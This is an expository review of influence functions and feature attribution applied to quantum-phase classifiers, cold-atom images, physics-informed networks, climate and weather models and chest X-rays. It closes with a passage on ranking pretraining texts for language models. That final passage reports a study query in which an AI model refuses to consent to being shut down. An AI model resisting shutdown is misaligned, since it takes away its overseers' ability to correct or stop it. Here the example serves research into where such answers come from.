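A stronger $V_2$ produces two more phases. With $V_1=J$, the liquid changes at $V_2=0.51V_1$ to a bond-order phase, in which the particles hop more readily across every second link of the ring. The order parameter of this phase is the alternation in hopping. At $V_2=1.7V_1$, a second charge-density wave appears, with the pattern 11001100.

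Dawid and colleagues trained a network on all three phases but gave it only two labels, "liquid" and "not liquid". Within the "not liquid" class, the training states formed two regions that differed in their influence on the prediction, whichever state was queried. They concluded that the network had learned two different patterns for recognising the class, and that influence functions had revealed a phase missing from the labels.

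They then relabelled the same states as "second wave" and "not second wave", which merged the liquid with the bond-order phase. This time the merged class showed no second region. Its most helpful states were scattered deep in the liquid, away from the bond-order phase, and the most helpful wave states stayed deep in their own phase instead of shifting with the query. They took this as a sign that the network had not learned the order parameter correctly and might be overfitting, or fitting details of the training data that don't generalise.

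A physicist who tried only the second labelling would have missed the bond-order phase, so finding no second region doesn't show that a class contains only one phase. The diagnosis of overfitting is also uncertain. When the researchers trained a network with all three correct labels, some of its influence patterns resembled the ones they had linked to overfitting, yet they concluded that this network had learned both order parameters. Comparing accuracy on training states and new states would test for overfitting more directly.

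### From the pattern to the quantity

The conclusion that the first network learned the order parameter depends on three premises:

1. Influence reflects which states the network treats as similar.
2. That similarity follows the order parameter.
3. No other quantity would produce the same pattern.

The 2020 study calls its results strong evidence for the conclusion. *Hessian-based toolbox for reliable and interpretable machine learning in physics* (Dawid, Huembeli and colleagues, 2021) is more cautious, describing the similarity as based on "the order parameter (or something related to it)".

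An influence score depends on how similar a training state is to the query, how badly the network fits that state, and how unusual the state is. Suppose the query has an order parameter of 0.9. One training state has the same order parameter, and the network gives its correct label a probability of 99.9%. Another has an order parameter of 0.3, and its correct label gets 90%. A classifier's gradient is roughly proportional to one minus the probability given to the correct label, which is 0.001 for the first state and 0.1 for the second. Even if the second state's gradient is only half as well aligned with the query's, its influence is about 50 times as large.

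The same problem appeared in the 2021 study, which used a slightly larger network of 1,675 parameters. Even for a query deep in the wave phase, the most helpful states were near the transition, where states are unusual. With relative influence, which divides each score by the size of the parameter change that the example causes, the most helpful states were much deeper in the phase. Near the transition, the two methods gave almost the same results. In the liquid, relative influence produced a flatter line, though some slope remained.

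In the original 720-parameter network, the helpful states followed the query under both methods. The plain influence pattern therefore depends on the architecture, and a network can fail to show the expected pattern without having learned the wrong quantity. Relative influence reduces this problem but risks circular reasoning. Its rankings agree better with the order parameter, which is part of its appeal, but if a physicist chooses the method for that reason, the agreement is weaker evidence about what the network learned.

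**Similarity and the order parameter.** Dawid and colleagues judged the match between influence and the order parameter from plots for a handful of queries and did not report a correlation. The smoothness of the plots also doesn't show which quantity the network used. The states themselves change smoothly with $V_1/J$, and any network whose gradients vary smoothly with its input would produce smooth curves within each phase. This holds even though the network received the states in random order, which Dawid and colleagues give as the reason the smooth curves must come from its own analysis of them.

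On a single line, any quantity that rises steadily puts the same states next to each other, so the most helpful states should lie near the query whichever of these quantities the network learned. The flat line in the liquid and the shift in the transfer test are better evidence, because they distinguish the order parameter from at least some of the alternatives.

**Other quantities.** One alternative is the probability of finding the particles in an alternating arrangement. A smaller ring, with two particles on four sites, is simple enough to work out by hand. With boundary conditions that make the ground state unique, the numbers are:

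| $V_1/J$ | Probability of 1010 or 0101 | Average density on every site | Order parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.5 | 0 |
| 1 | 59% | 0.5 | 0 |
| 10 | 94% | 0.5 | 0 |
| 40 | 99.5% | 0.5 | 0 |

The order parameter stays at zero because the two alternating patterns are equally likely and their densities average out. It becomes nonzero only when a field selects one of them. The probability rises throughout, including at weak repulsion. A network using this probability would distinguish between liquid states, so its influence plot could have a slope there, as the observed one did. The network would also tend to follow the transition when $V_2$ moves it, because the next-nearest-neighbour repulsion makes alternating arrangements less favourable.

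This calculation doesn't show that Dawid and colleagues' network used the probability, because the slope could have other explanations, including larger gradients near the transition. But it makes the remark that the influence patterns don't depend on the field important. Without a field, a ground state can mix the two patterns equally, and the order parameter is then zero even deep in the wave phase. If the remark is right, the network may have used something closer to the probability.

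A direct test would be to give the network an equal mixture of the two patterns. The order parameter of this state is zero, but the probability of an alternating arrangement is as high as in a pure wave. If the network classified the mixture as a liquid, that would be evidence that it uses the order parameter rather than this probability, although the state would be unlike any in its training data.

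### Cold atoms and an irrelevant quantity

In the 2020 data, no irrelevant property varied independently of the phase, so the experiment could not have revealed a network's reliance on one. A later experiment with real atoms did reveal such reliance. In *Unsupervised machine learning of topological phase transitions from experimental data*, Käming, Dawid and colleagues (2021) analysed 10,436 images of potassium atoms in a hexagonal lattice made of laser light. Shaking the lattice can put the atoms into topological phases, which have no local order parameter. An integer called the Chern number distinguishes them, and here it can be −1, 0 or 1.

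The atoms also swing back and forth in time with the shaking. The micromotion phase is the point in this cycle when the camera took the image. It shifts the bright spot in the image but does not affect the Chern number.

Käming and colleagues trained a convolutional network to tell Chern number 0 from −1 along a line of increasing shaking frequency. For a query near the transition, the most influential images, both helpful and harmful, were similar to the query in shaking frequency and in micromotion phase, the point in the shaking cycle at which the image was taken. The similarity in frequency was expected, since frequency drives the transition, but the micromotion phase was physically irrelevant. The researchers then used a second network to redraw every image as if it had been taken at the same phase. After they retrained the classifier on the new images, the most influential ones were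 scattered across the original phases. Accuracy was similar before and after, so it would not have revealed the problem.

This case differs somewhat from Clever Hans because the camera sampled many points in the cycle for each setting, so the micromotion phase alone probably couldn't predict the label. The network may instead have learned partly separate ways of recognising the topological phases at different points in the cycle. Influence shows that the micromotion phase affected how the network compared images, but not that changing it would flip a prediction. Showing the network the same settings at several points in the cycle would test whether it does.

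The 2021 toolbox study found a similar dependence in the simulated chain. Multiplying all 924 numbers of a quantum state by −1 leaves the physical state unchanged, so a good classifier should ignore the overall sign. Dawid and colleagues trained a network on equal numbers of positive and negative versions, and it was highly accurate on both. Yet the training states split into two groups by sign, especially near the transition, and the most influential ones always had the same sign as the query. The states in that group still formed the smooth curve that had served as evidence for the order parameter. A network can therefore produce the expected pattern while depending on something irrelevant.

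A few negative states among many positive ones stood out from the curve. Such anomalies are easier for influence functions to find, because a state only has to look different from its neighbours.

### Two topological phases under one label

Käming and colleagues also looked for hidden phases, as in the chain. A separate method had divided their data into low, intermediate and high shaking frequencies, but it couldn't distinguish the two topological phases at intermediate frequencies. They trained a network on the three labels and computed influence for an intermediate query. The influence values of the intermediate images formed two plateaus, which matched Chern numbers −1 and 1. The average influence differed between the plateaus by almost a factor of ten, and influence dropped below zero in the gaps between them.

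The difference in height would be weak evidence by itself, because influence also varied about sixfold with the direction of shaking within the low-frequency phase, which the researchers treated as a single phase. The drops below zero are more convincing, because they mean that images with the same label as the query worsened the network's prediction for it. The network was also given only images with the micromotion removed. The researchers note that an analysis of the original images would have had to account for the effect of micromotion.

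### Retraining tests missing from the phase studies

None of these three studies reports comparing its influence estimates with the effects of retraining. The cold-atom study calls such a comparison "prohibitively expensive" because it would take one training run for every pair of a training image and a query. That overstates the number of runs, since a network retrained without one image can be tested on every query. For a network with 720 parameters, retraining without a few dozen chosen states should take little compute.

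The estimates may well be accurate, since influence functions worked best on small networks with a penalty on large parameters in Basu and colleagues' experiments. But Dawid and colleagues recommend stopping training before the network becomes too accurate, which can violate the assumption that training has converged.

A retraining test would work better with groups of states than with single ones, because neighbouring ground states are almost identical and removing one would change little. A researcher could remove all the wave states with order parameters between 0.4 and 0.6 and check whether the loss rises most on queries in the same range. If it does, that would support the influence scores. But the alternating-arrangement probability rises along the same line as the order parameter, so the test wouldn't show which of them the network used.

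### Networks trained on differential equations

Physics-informed neural networks learn from a differential equation instead of labelled examples. The network takes a position as input and predicts, for example, a fluid's velocity and pressure there. Its loss measures how badly the predictions violate the equation at sampled points inside the region, plus how badly they violate the conditions at the edges. Each sampled point serves as a training example. *PINNfluence* (Naujoks, Krasowski et al., 2024) adapts influence functions to this setting. These functions can estimate how a prediction would change if the researcher added or removed a point, a region or an entire part of the loss.

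Three networks were trained on the flow of a fluid past a cylinder. The first used 10,000 points and solved the problem well. The second used the same number of points, but its equation was missing a term. The third used the correct equation but only 2,000 points, and performed badly. Because the faults were known in advance, the experiment could test whether influence told the networks apart.

One of their measures is a directional indicator. The fluid flows from left to right, and $x$ is the horizontal position. With $I(z,q)$ for the influence of training point $z$ on the prediction at $q$, the indicator is

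$$\mathrm{DI}(q)=\frac{\sum_{z:\,x_z>x_q}|I(z,q)|}{\sum_z|I(z,q)|}.$$

Naujoks and colleagues say a high value means that a point mainly affects predictions further downstream. But the formula as written measures how much a prediction depends on training points downstream of it, which is the reverse. The physics also doesn't give a precise target, because pressure and viscosity carry effects upstream too. The researchers call their indicators heuristic and report that the indicators helped distinguish the three networks.

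Any example that a network fits perfectly has zero influence, so a point where the network satisfies the equation exactly has none, however important it was during training. A map of influence therefore shows how the remaining errors would shift the solution, which is not quite the same as how the fluid in one place affects the fluid in another.

Krasowski, Naujoks and colleagues (2026), in a later paper also called *PINNfluence*, extended the method to several equations. Poorly trained networks depended heavily on the starting conditions, while well-trained ones drew on points from the whole problem. This difference can help diagnose a network that appears to have solved a problem but hasn't. It doesn't by itself show that the well-trained networks represent the right physical quantity.

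Influence scores can also guide the choice of training points. In *Leveraging Influence Functions for Resampling Data in Physics-Informed Neural Networks*, Naujoks, Krasowski and colleagues (2025) found that selecting points this way could improve prediction accuracy. That tests whether the scores are useful for choosing training data, but not whether each score matches the effect of removing its point.

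### Traffic that has to add up

Researchers can also build a physical law into the network so that it doesn't have to learn the law. Attari, Fan and Royset (2026), in *Understanding Data Influence in Transportation Networks*, did this for traffic at 318 freeway stations around Sacramento. Their network predicts the next hour's flow at every station. A final layer then adjusts the predictions to satisfy 62 conservation equations, each of which fixes the difference between the flows at two consecutive stations.

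If two stations should have equal flows and the network predicts 1,000 and 1,100 vehicles an hour, the layer changes both to 1,050. Raising one raw prediction by 10 and lowering the other by 10 would not change the result, but an influence function that ignores the layer would still count those changes. Attari and colleagues avoid this by differentiating through the layer, which removes the part of each gradient that would violate conservation. For a gradient of $(3,1)$ on the two predictions, the layer keeps $(2,2)$ and removes $(1,-1)$, so 80% of the squared length remains. The average in the traffic data was 92%.

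The typical prediction error was about 265 vehicles an hour with or without the constraints. But the unconstrained network violated the conservation equations by an average of 122 vehicles an hour, while the constrained one satisfied them almost exactly. As with the micromotion, accuracy alone wasn't enough to tell whether the network's predictions were consistent with the physics.

Attari and colleagues retrained their networks to test a score for stations, not the influence of single training examples. The score measures how strongly a station's forecast responds when the parameters move in the direction that influence functions identify as most relevant to the queries. When they hid the ten highest-scoring stations' data during training, the average error rose by more than 40%, while hiding the ten lowest-scoring stations' data hardly changed it.

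The contrast is large, but a much simpler score, such as how busy each station is, might have produced it too. Of the 30 highest-scoring stations, 26 were also among the 30 busiest, and the researchers did not retrain the network without the ten busiest stations or ten random ones for comparison. They also hid the stations' data during training but restored it for the test, so some of the extra error may come from giving the network inputs it had never learned to use.

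### Susceptibilities

Physicists often care more about a condition that many training examples share, such as temperature or density, than about any single example. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (Hitchcock, Delaney and colleagues, 2026) measures how a network responds to a small change in such a condition. The term "susceptibility" comes from magnetism, where it means the rate at which magnetisation changes with an external field.

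Let $h$ be the condition, $L^h$ the average loss on data generated under it, and $\phi$ some measure of the network's performance. The method makes many small random changes to the trained parameters $w$, favouring those that keep the loss low. The susceptibility is then approximately

$$\chi=-\operatorname{Cov}_w\!\Big(\phi(w),\,\frac{\partial L^h}{\partial h}(w)\Big),$$

where the covariance measures how far the two quantities rise and fall together as the parameters vary. If $h$ is the weight of a single training example and $\phi$ is the loss on a query, this becomes a Bayesian influence function. Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, propose that method as a way to avoid inverting the Hessian.

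Hitchcock and colleagues tested the idea on percolation, the study of connected paths through random grids. They filled each site of a 16 × 16 grid with probability $h$ and kept only the grids with a connected path of filled sites from bottom to top. They then trained a transformer with 15 million parameters to generate such grids one site at a time, using data with $h$ between 0.35 and 0.6.

Most sites don't affect whether a path exists, but they dominated the overall susceptibility. The researchers therefore isolated the critical sites, which must be filled for the path to continue. The susceptibility from these sites suggested that sparser grids would make percolation easier to learn. They checked this by retraining on data weighted towards low or high $h$. Networks trained on a larger share of sparse grids learned to build tall connected clusters faster, and those trained on a larger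 share of dense grids learned more slowly. Simpler measures, such as the loss or the size of its gradient, did not predict this as cleanly.

Here, retraining confirmed a prediction about what the network would learn from different data. The phase studies included no such test. The prediction covered only the direction of the effect of a broad shift in the data, so confirming it doesn't show that the method would rank individual grids correctly.

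In their other experiment, a transformer learned to predict the motion of particles that fall and collide in a box. No natural condition $h$ was available, so Hitchcock and colleagues created one by giving more weight to states with larger total collision forces. Early in training, the susceptibility of the attention layers was positive, meaning that more collisions would have raised the loss. It turned negative just as the network's errors on colliding particles fell rapidly. The researchers conclude that the attention layers help handle collisions.

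The timing supports that conclusion, but the researchers did not test it by changing the attention layers or the training data. The whole network's susceptibility stayed flat, so someone who didn't already suspect the attention layers could have missed the signal. They also did not systematically study how the results depend on the random sampling settings. Both systems were simulations in which the researchers could choose a physically meaningful quantity in advance.

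## Feature attribution in science, tested against known answers

The physicists who studied quantum phases used influence functions to find the training states that most affected a network's prediction. Researchers in weather forecasting, climate science and medicine more often use feature attribution, which scores how much each part of the input contributed to the prediction, such as the temperature at each point on a map. It needs only the trained network, so they don't have to invert a Hessian or keep the training data. But the common methods give different scores for the same prediction, and scores that look sensible to an expert may have little to do with how the network made the prediction.

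### How the main methods score an input

A network maps an input with features $x_1,\dots,x_d$ to an output $f(x)$. The simplest attribution score is the gradient, $\partial f/\partial x_i$, the rate at which the output changes when feature $i$ changes slightly. This measures the output's sensitivity to the feature, not the feature's contribution. If the output is twice a temperature anomaly, the gradient is 2 whether the anomaly is +1 or −1, but the anomaly adds 2 to the output in the first case and subtracts 2 in the second. Multiplying the gradient by the feature's value gives a score called input × gradient, which equals the contribution for a linear function but can be far off for a curved one.

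Integrated gradients allow for curvature by averaging the gradient along a straight line from a baseline $\hat x$ to the input:

$$A_i=(x_i-\hat x_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\big(\hat x+\alpha(x-\hat x)\big)\,d\alpha.$$

The baseline is an input chosen for comparison, such as a black image. The scores add up to $f(x)-f(\hat x)$, a property called completeness.

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its players:

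$$A_i=\sum_{S\not\ni i}\frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\big[f(S\cup\{i\})-f(S)\big].$$

Here $f(S)$ is the output when the features in the set $S$ keep their values and baseline values replace the rest. The formula amounts to switching the features on one at a time, in every possible order, and averaging the change in output when feature $i$ is switched on. Twenty features have about a million subsets, so SHAP, the usual family of Shapley methods, mostly relies on approximations.

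The table applies these methods to $f=x_1^2x_2$ at the point $(2,1)$, where the output is 4. The baseline is zero.

| Method | Score of $x_1$ | Score of $x_2$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Input × gradient | 8 | 4 | 12 |
| Integrated gradients | 2.67 | 1.33 | 4 |
| Shapley values | 2 | 2 | 4 |

Integrated gradients and Shapley values both divide the whole output between the two features, but they divide it differently. The Shapley values are equal because the output is zero if either feature is missing.

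Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the output and distributes it backward through the network. The relevance $R_j$ of each neuron goes to the neurons that feed it, in proportion to what each contributed:

$$R_i=\sum_j\frac{a_iw_{ij}}{\sum_k a_kw_{kj}}\,R_j,$$

where $a_i$ is the activity of neuron $i$ and $w_{ij}$ the weight of its connection to neuron $j$. Suppose an output neuron receives contributions of 4 and −1, so the output is 3. This rule, LRP-z, assigns relevances of 4 and −1. A popular alternative, the α1β0 rule, counts only positive contributions and assigns 3 and 0. In networks whose neurons replace negative values with zero, as most of those below do, LRP-z is equivalent to input × gradient.

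### Two variables that are always equal

Suppose $x_1$ and $x_2$ are equal in every example a scientist has. The models $2x_1$ and $x_1+x_2$ then make identical predictions on those examples, so no amount of such data can show which model is right.

The functions $2x_1$ and $x_1+x_2$ are equal whenever $x_1=x_2$, but their attributions differ. Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff (2022) explain in *Carefully choose the baseline* that feature $i$ of a linear model contributes $w_i(x_i-\hat x_i)$, where $w_i$ is its weight and $\hat x_i$ is its baseline value. At the input $(3,3)$, with a baseline of zero, integrated gradients and Shapley values both give $(6,0)$ for $2x_1$ and $(3,3)$ for $x_1+x_2$. Each attribution correctly describes the function it was computed from, but neither identifies the physical cause, which could be $x_1$, $x_2$, both, or a third quantity that drives them.

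The function a network learns may depend on how it was trained. A penalty on the sum of squared weights favours $x_1+x_2$, whose squared weights sum to 2, over $2x_1$, whose squared weight is 4. A scientist who took the scores $(3,3)$ as evidence that both variables matter might be seeing only the effect of the penalty. To tell the models apart, the scientist needs an example where the variables differ, such as $(3,0)$, where $2x_1$ predicts 6 and $x_1+x_2$ predicts 3.

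Neighbouring points on a weather map are often strongly correlated, so computing Shapley values requires the network's output for combinations that never occur, such as a heatwave at one point and a normal day next to it. In *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, a review with its own experiments, Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026) report that nobody has measured how much this distorts attributions in realistic models of the Earth system. They describe a study of monsoon storms in which Hunt and Turner removed variables until no two of those left had a correlation of 0.5 or more. This makes the scores easier to interpret, but a high score may belong partly to a variable they removed.

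Another remedy is to score correlated features as a group. In the example, the pair gets a score of 6 under either model. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that scoring features separately can fail even for very simple functions with one group of correlated features, and that scoring groups can avoid this. Group scores don't show which member of the group matters, but that can't be determined from the data anyway.

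### The effect of the baseline

Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff trained a network on simulated climate data to estimate the global mean temperature from a map of one year's temperatures. The estimate is meant to leave out natural fluctuations such as El Niño. For a simulated 2022, the network estimated 15.4 °C. They explained this estimate using integrated gradients and a version of SHAP, with four baselines.

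| Baseline | Network's output for it | Regions with the largest scores |
|---|---|---|
| Zero everywhere | About 0 °C | Most of the zone between 55°S and 55°N, and parts of Antarctica |
| Average of 1850–1880 | 14.1 °C | Land and mid-latitude oceans, including the Himalayas and eastern Asia |
| The year 2025 | 15.7 °C | North Pacific and Southern Ocean |
| Average of 2070–2100 | 18 °C | The Himalayas, eastern Asia, North America and the same two oceans |

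For each baseline, the two methods gave nearly identical maps. The researchers conclude that each baseline corresponds to a different question, such as why 2022 was warmer than the late nineteenth century.

They interpret the map for the zero baseline as a sign that the network has learned how the tropics store heat. But part of the pattern may come from the Celsius scale. With a zero baseline, any place close to 0 °C gets a score near zero, however much weight the network gives it. An equivalent network that took kelvins, with a baseline of zero kelvin, would make the same predictions but produce a different map.

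### Synthetic data with known contributions

A map that looks right to a climate scientist may still misdescribe the network. Mamalakis, Ebert-Uphoff and Barnes (2021), in *Neural Network Attribution Methods for Problems in Geoscience*, therefore built a dataset with known contributions. They generated a million artificial maps of sea surface temperature, each with 458 grid points and realistic correlations between them. The output was a sum of 458 separate functions, one for each point:

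$$F(x)=C_1(x_1)+C_2(x_2)+\dots+C_{458}(x_{458}).$$

The points do not interact and each $C_i(0)$ is zero, so point $i$ contributes exactly $C_i(x_i)$ relative to a zero baseline. A network trained on these maps explained just over 99% of the variation in the output.

Across 100,000 test maps, the average correlation with the true contributions was about 0.8 for input × gradient, integrated gradients and LRP-z. It was close to zero for plain gradients, which measure sensitivity rather than contribution. The α1β0 rule mixed up positive and negative contributions. In one case, it highlighted the Atlantic as a positive influence when its true contribution was negative.

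This is an easy test for methods that divide an output into parts, because there are no interactions. The best methods still scored only 0.8, even though the network was almost perfectly accurate. Because the inputs are correlated, the network may have spread some of a point's contribution over its neighbours. The attributions could then be faithful to the network but differ from the formula behind the data.

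*Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods* (Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff, 2022), by the same three researchers, used a different task. A convolutional network classified images by whether circles or squares covered more of the area, with slightly over 99% accuracy. In the examples shown, input × gradient and integrated gradients had correlations of only 0.5 to 0.6 with the known answer. A combination of two LRP rules did best, at 0.8 to 0.9, while the α1β0 rule alone reached 0.1 to 0.2.

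They blame the lower scores partly on gradient shattering, which makes gradients noisier as networks get deeper. When they used a deeper network to count atmospheric rivers (long bands of moist air) in simulated weather, the gradient maps were too noisy to interpret. But the known answer for the circles and squares gives every pixel in a shape the same importance. If a network estimated the size of a square from its edges, a map that highlighted only the edges would correctly show what the network used but would score lower.

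In another test, the researchers subtracted 1 from every pixel and adjusted the network so that its predictions stayed the same. Input × gradient, integrated gradients and most LRP rules then assigned zero attribution to the inside of each shape, where the pixels had become zero, and highlighted the outlines. Changing the units of real measurements could affect attributions in the same way.

### Networks with random weights

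A saliency map should change if the network it explains changes. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested this by replacing a trained network's weights with random ones, starting at the output layer and working down. They also trained networks on randomly shuffled labels. These networks memorised their training data but did no better than chance on new images.

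Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed both tests. Grad-CAM uses gradients at the last convolutional layer to produce a coarse heat map. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, produced almost the same maps before and after the researchers randomised every layer. Its maps resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that needs no training.

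With integrated gradients and input × gradient, the outline of a bird was still visible after the researchers had randomised many layers, because these methods multiply by the input, which contains the bird. But the signs of the scores became unrelated to the original ones almost as soon as the randomisation began. Someone who looked only at the brightness of the map could have mistaken it for a real explanation.

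*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the result of the original sanity check depends on the images. It used images with two objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation highlighted the relevant object for the trained network and gave a visibly different map for a network with random weights. So failing the original check doesn't prove that a method is useless for every task. Passing it is also weak evidence that a method's maps are correct, since a map can depend on the weights and still be wrong.

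### What a complete attribution cannot tell

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proved a limit that applies to integrated gradients and SHAP. Both methods are complete and linear. Linear means that if the output is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature gets the score its own function would get alone.

An example with one feature shows the reason for the limit. With an input of 3 and a baseline of 0, completeness forces the score to equal $f(3)-f(0)$. The function $f(x)=x$ gets a score of 3. So does a function that climbs from 0 at $x=0$ to 4 at $x=2$ and then falls by 1 per unit, reaching 3 at $x=3$. Raising the input slightly above 3 increases the first function and lowers the second, which their gradients of 1 and −1 show but their scores do not.

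Bilodeau and colleagues show that such pairs exist for any two kinds of behaviour near the input if the baseline lies at least partly outside the region of interest and the class of possible models includes functions made of a few straight pieces, as the class of neural networks does. Under these conditions, no test based only on the score is guaranteed to beat random guessing.

That result describes the worst case, and networks trained on real data might avoid it. The researchers therefore trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets and tested whether attribution methods could tell if raising a single feature would increase the output, and if changing it would affect the output much at all. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients and other local methods sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did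 well on images. The image result is weaker evidence about heat maps as people use them, because the researchers tested single pixels and people look at regions.

These results are compatible with the correlation of 0.8 on the sea surface data, because Mamalakis and colleagues asked how much each point contributed relative to zero, which is what integrated gradients measure, while Bilodeau and colleagues asked what would happen if a feature changed a little. For the second question, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend changing the feature and running the network again. They calculate that, for ten features and a network whose output can't change too abruptly, about 20,000 runs would be enough to detect a dependence more than 90% of the time, with no false alarms.

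### Shortcuts in chest X-rays

Feature maps have a better record as a source of hypotheses that researchers then test. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2021) examined networks that seemed to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. The positive and negative images came largely from different collections, so the networks could rely on any difference between the collections instead of signs of the disease. Heat maps highlighted the lungs, but also the markers that label the left or right side of the body. Swapping these markers between images changed the networks' outputs. The networks also did much worse on X-rays from other hospitals.

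Zech, Badgeley and colleagues had found a similar problem with pneumonia in 2018. They trained a network to recognise which hospital system an X-ray came from, and it was almost always right. Its heat maps highlighted the metal tokens that technicians place in the corner of the image. Pneumonia was far more common at one hospital than at the others, so a network trained to detect the disease could do well by recognising the hospital. The maps show that the image contained information about the hospital, but not how much the pneumonia classifier used it. The classifier's lower accuracy at an outside hospital suggests that it did use some hospital-specific information.

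### Do AI weather models respond to the right inputs?

Weather forecasters have an unusual advantage in checking feature maps because many of their physics-based models come with an adjoint, a program that calculates how a forecast would change with each part of the starting conditions. The gradient of an AI weather model measures the same kind of sensitivity, so researchers can compare it directly with the adjoint's output.

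*Are AI weather models learning atmospheric physics?* (2025) compared an AI model with a physics-based model on a European storm called Xynthia. Jorge Baño-Medina led the study for CW3E, a research centre at the University of California San Diego. As Higgs and colleagues describe it, both models traced the wind energy over the Bay of Biscay to the same narrow filament of moisture, though the AI model's map was smoother. This agreement is encouraging, but it concerns only one storm.

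Tian, Holdaway and Kleist obtained worse results in 2026 with two other models. According to Higgs and colleagues, GraphCast, a network that forecasts the whole globe, overestimated the effect of moisture by a factor of ten. Its sensitivity stayed where the disturbance was and lacked the upstream pattern that moving air should produce. NeuralGCM, which combines physical equations with learned parts, had noisy sensitivities across the levels of the atmosphere. The gradients were numerically exact, so the errors came from what the models had learned. The two studies' results may differ simply because they used different models and weather situations. The reference in each study was also a model, whose sensitivities only approximate those of the real atmosphere.

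Higgs and colleagues avoided that uncertainty by using the Lorenz system, three equations that produce chaotic motion around two lobes. They trained a network to predict the system's state a short time ahead, and its predictions explained 99.99% of the variation. Because they knew the equations, they could calculate the correct gradient at every point, as well as reference values for input × gradient and integrated gradients.

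The attributions agreed least with the physics on the stable parts of the lobes, where the forecasts were best, and more in the corridor between the lobes, where a small disturbance can determine which way the system goes. The researchers expect any model to make larger errors in the corridor, because disturbances grow quickly there. They take the match between the network's sensitivities and the true ones there as a sign that it has learned the local dynamics. On the lobes, errors grow slowly, so a network with the wrong sensitivities can still forecast well, just as a staircase with tiny steps can stay very close to a smooth ramp although its slope is wrong almost everywhere. The link between forecast error and this local geometry was weak, with a rank correlation of 0.23. Nobody has yet checked whether full-scale weather models behave the same way.

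*Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (2026) gives further evidence that accurate weather models can have the wrong sensitivities. It reports that AI weather models lack the butterfly effect, in which tiny differences in the starting conditions grow very fast. It attributes both this failing and the models' surprising accuracy to the same cause. If so, selecting models for accuracy won't correct their sensitivities.

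Some newer models have no physics-based counterpart to compare with. *Using data assimilation tools to dissect GraphDOP* (2025) calculates sensitivities at three stages of training for a network trained directly on observations. Higgs and colleagues report that the patterns were physically coherent, judging by what experts expect to see. *Sensitivity Analysis for Climate Science with Generative Flow Models* (2025) checks the gradients of generative climate models by changing the inputs slightly and rerunning the models. This confirms that the gradients match the models' behaviour, but doesn't test whether the models represent the climate accurately.

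### Which features of which training examples

All these methods can only highlight something that is in the input. Bacha and George built a case where the mistakes came from something missing from the input. They added a red square to the corner of the training photographs of sheep, then trained a network to tell sheep from cows. The network came to rely on the square and often mistook sheep without one for cows. For one such mistake, Grad-CAM highlighted the sheep, which gave no hint that the missing square was the problem.

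Their alternative, training feature attribution, applies feature attribution to an influence score instead of a prediction. They score a training image $z$ by the cosine similarity between its gradient and the query's, and then differentiate that score with respect to the training image's pixels:

$$\nabla_{x_z}\cos\big(\nabla_\theta L(q,\hat\theta),\,\nabla_\theta L(z,\hat\theta)\big).$$

Bacha and George average the result over 50 slightly altered copies of each image to reduce noise. For the misclassified sheep, the most influential training images were photographs of sheep with the red square, and the heat map over one of them highlighted the square. The ranking alone would not have shown whether the square or the sheep made those images influential, because they contained both.

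In another case, the network mistook a sheep for a dog. One of the two most harmful training images showed a dalmatian, and the other showed a dog and a sheep together. The heat map for the second image highlighted the dog. This plausibly explains the mistake, but the researchers did not test the explanation by removing those images and retraining the network.

They ran a numerical test on small colour photographs. They took 1,000 pairs of a query and an influential image, kept the 20% of pixels with the highest scores in the influential image, and replaced the rest with an average value. One training step on the altered image lowered the loss on the query by 0.078 on average. When they kept a random 20% of the pixels instead, the loss rose by 0.083. The scores therefore pick out useful pixels. But the influential images came from a set that the network had not trained on, so the test shows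 which pixels would help if the network trained on them, and can't show which pixels affected its earlier training.

### Choosing a map, a ranking or both

A feature map is enough when the suspected cause is visible in the query and someone can change it, as with the markers on the X-rays. It is also the natural choice for a weather forecast, where the question is which part of today's atmosphere matters, since a list of similar days from the training data wouldn't show that.

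An influence ranking is more useful than a feature map when the fault is in the labels or the choice of training examples. A feature map of an email can't show that someone mislabelled similar emails. A ranking also suits properties that are spread over the whole input. In the quantum-phase studies, a feature map would have been 924 scores with no obvious meaning, whereas the physicists could plot each training state's influence against a known quantity.

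It makes sense to use a feature map and an influence ranking together when the map shows what the network responds to and we want to know where it learned this, or when the map shows nothing wrong but the prediction is still a mistake. If the map and the ranking point to the same feature, their agreement is weaker confirmation than it seems, because both usually rely on gradients of the same network. Changing the feature in the query tests whether this network uses it, while retraining on data without the feature tests whether the network learned to use it from those examples.

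## Reading the most influential documents of language models

For most language model outputs, nobody knows in advance which training texts were responsible. Researchers can rank the texts by influence, read the highest-ranked ones and look for what they have in common. Several claims about how large models reason and why they misbehave depend on such readings.

### The first large study

In 2023, Grosse and colleagues used the EK-FAC approximation to rank training passages for four models with 810 million to 52 billion parameters. Each query consisted of a prompt and a completion. In one query, the prompt asked an AI assistant to consent to being shut down, and the completion was its refusal. A passage's score estimates how much one extra copy of it in the training data would raise the log-probability of the completion. A score of 1 means the completion would become about 2.7 times as likely,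 and a score of 0.1 means it would become about 11% more likely.

Many of the completions came from a larger model further trained as an assistant, whereas the scores measure how pretraining documents influenced the smaller models. The scores can suggest where a pretrained model learned this kind of answer, but they don't explain why the assistant gave it.

For most results, the researchers scanned unfiltered passages instead of candidates from a keyword search, because they had estimated that about 5 million unfiltered passages would usually contain as many highly influential ones as the search could find. With a keyword filter, two queries may also have different lists of influential passages only because the search returned different candidates for each.

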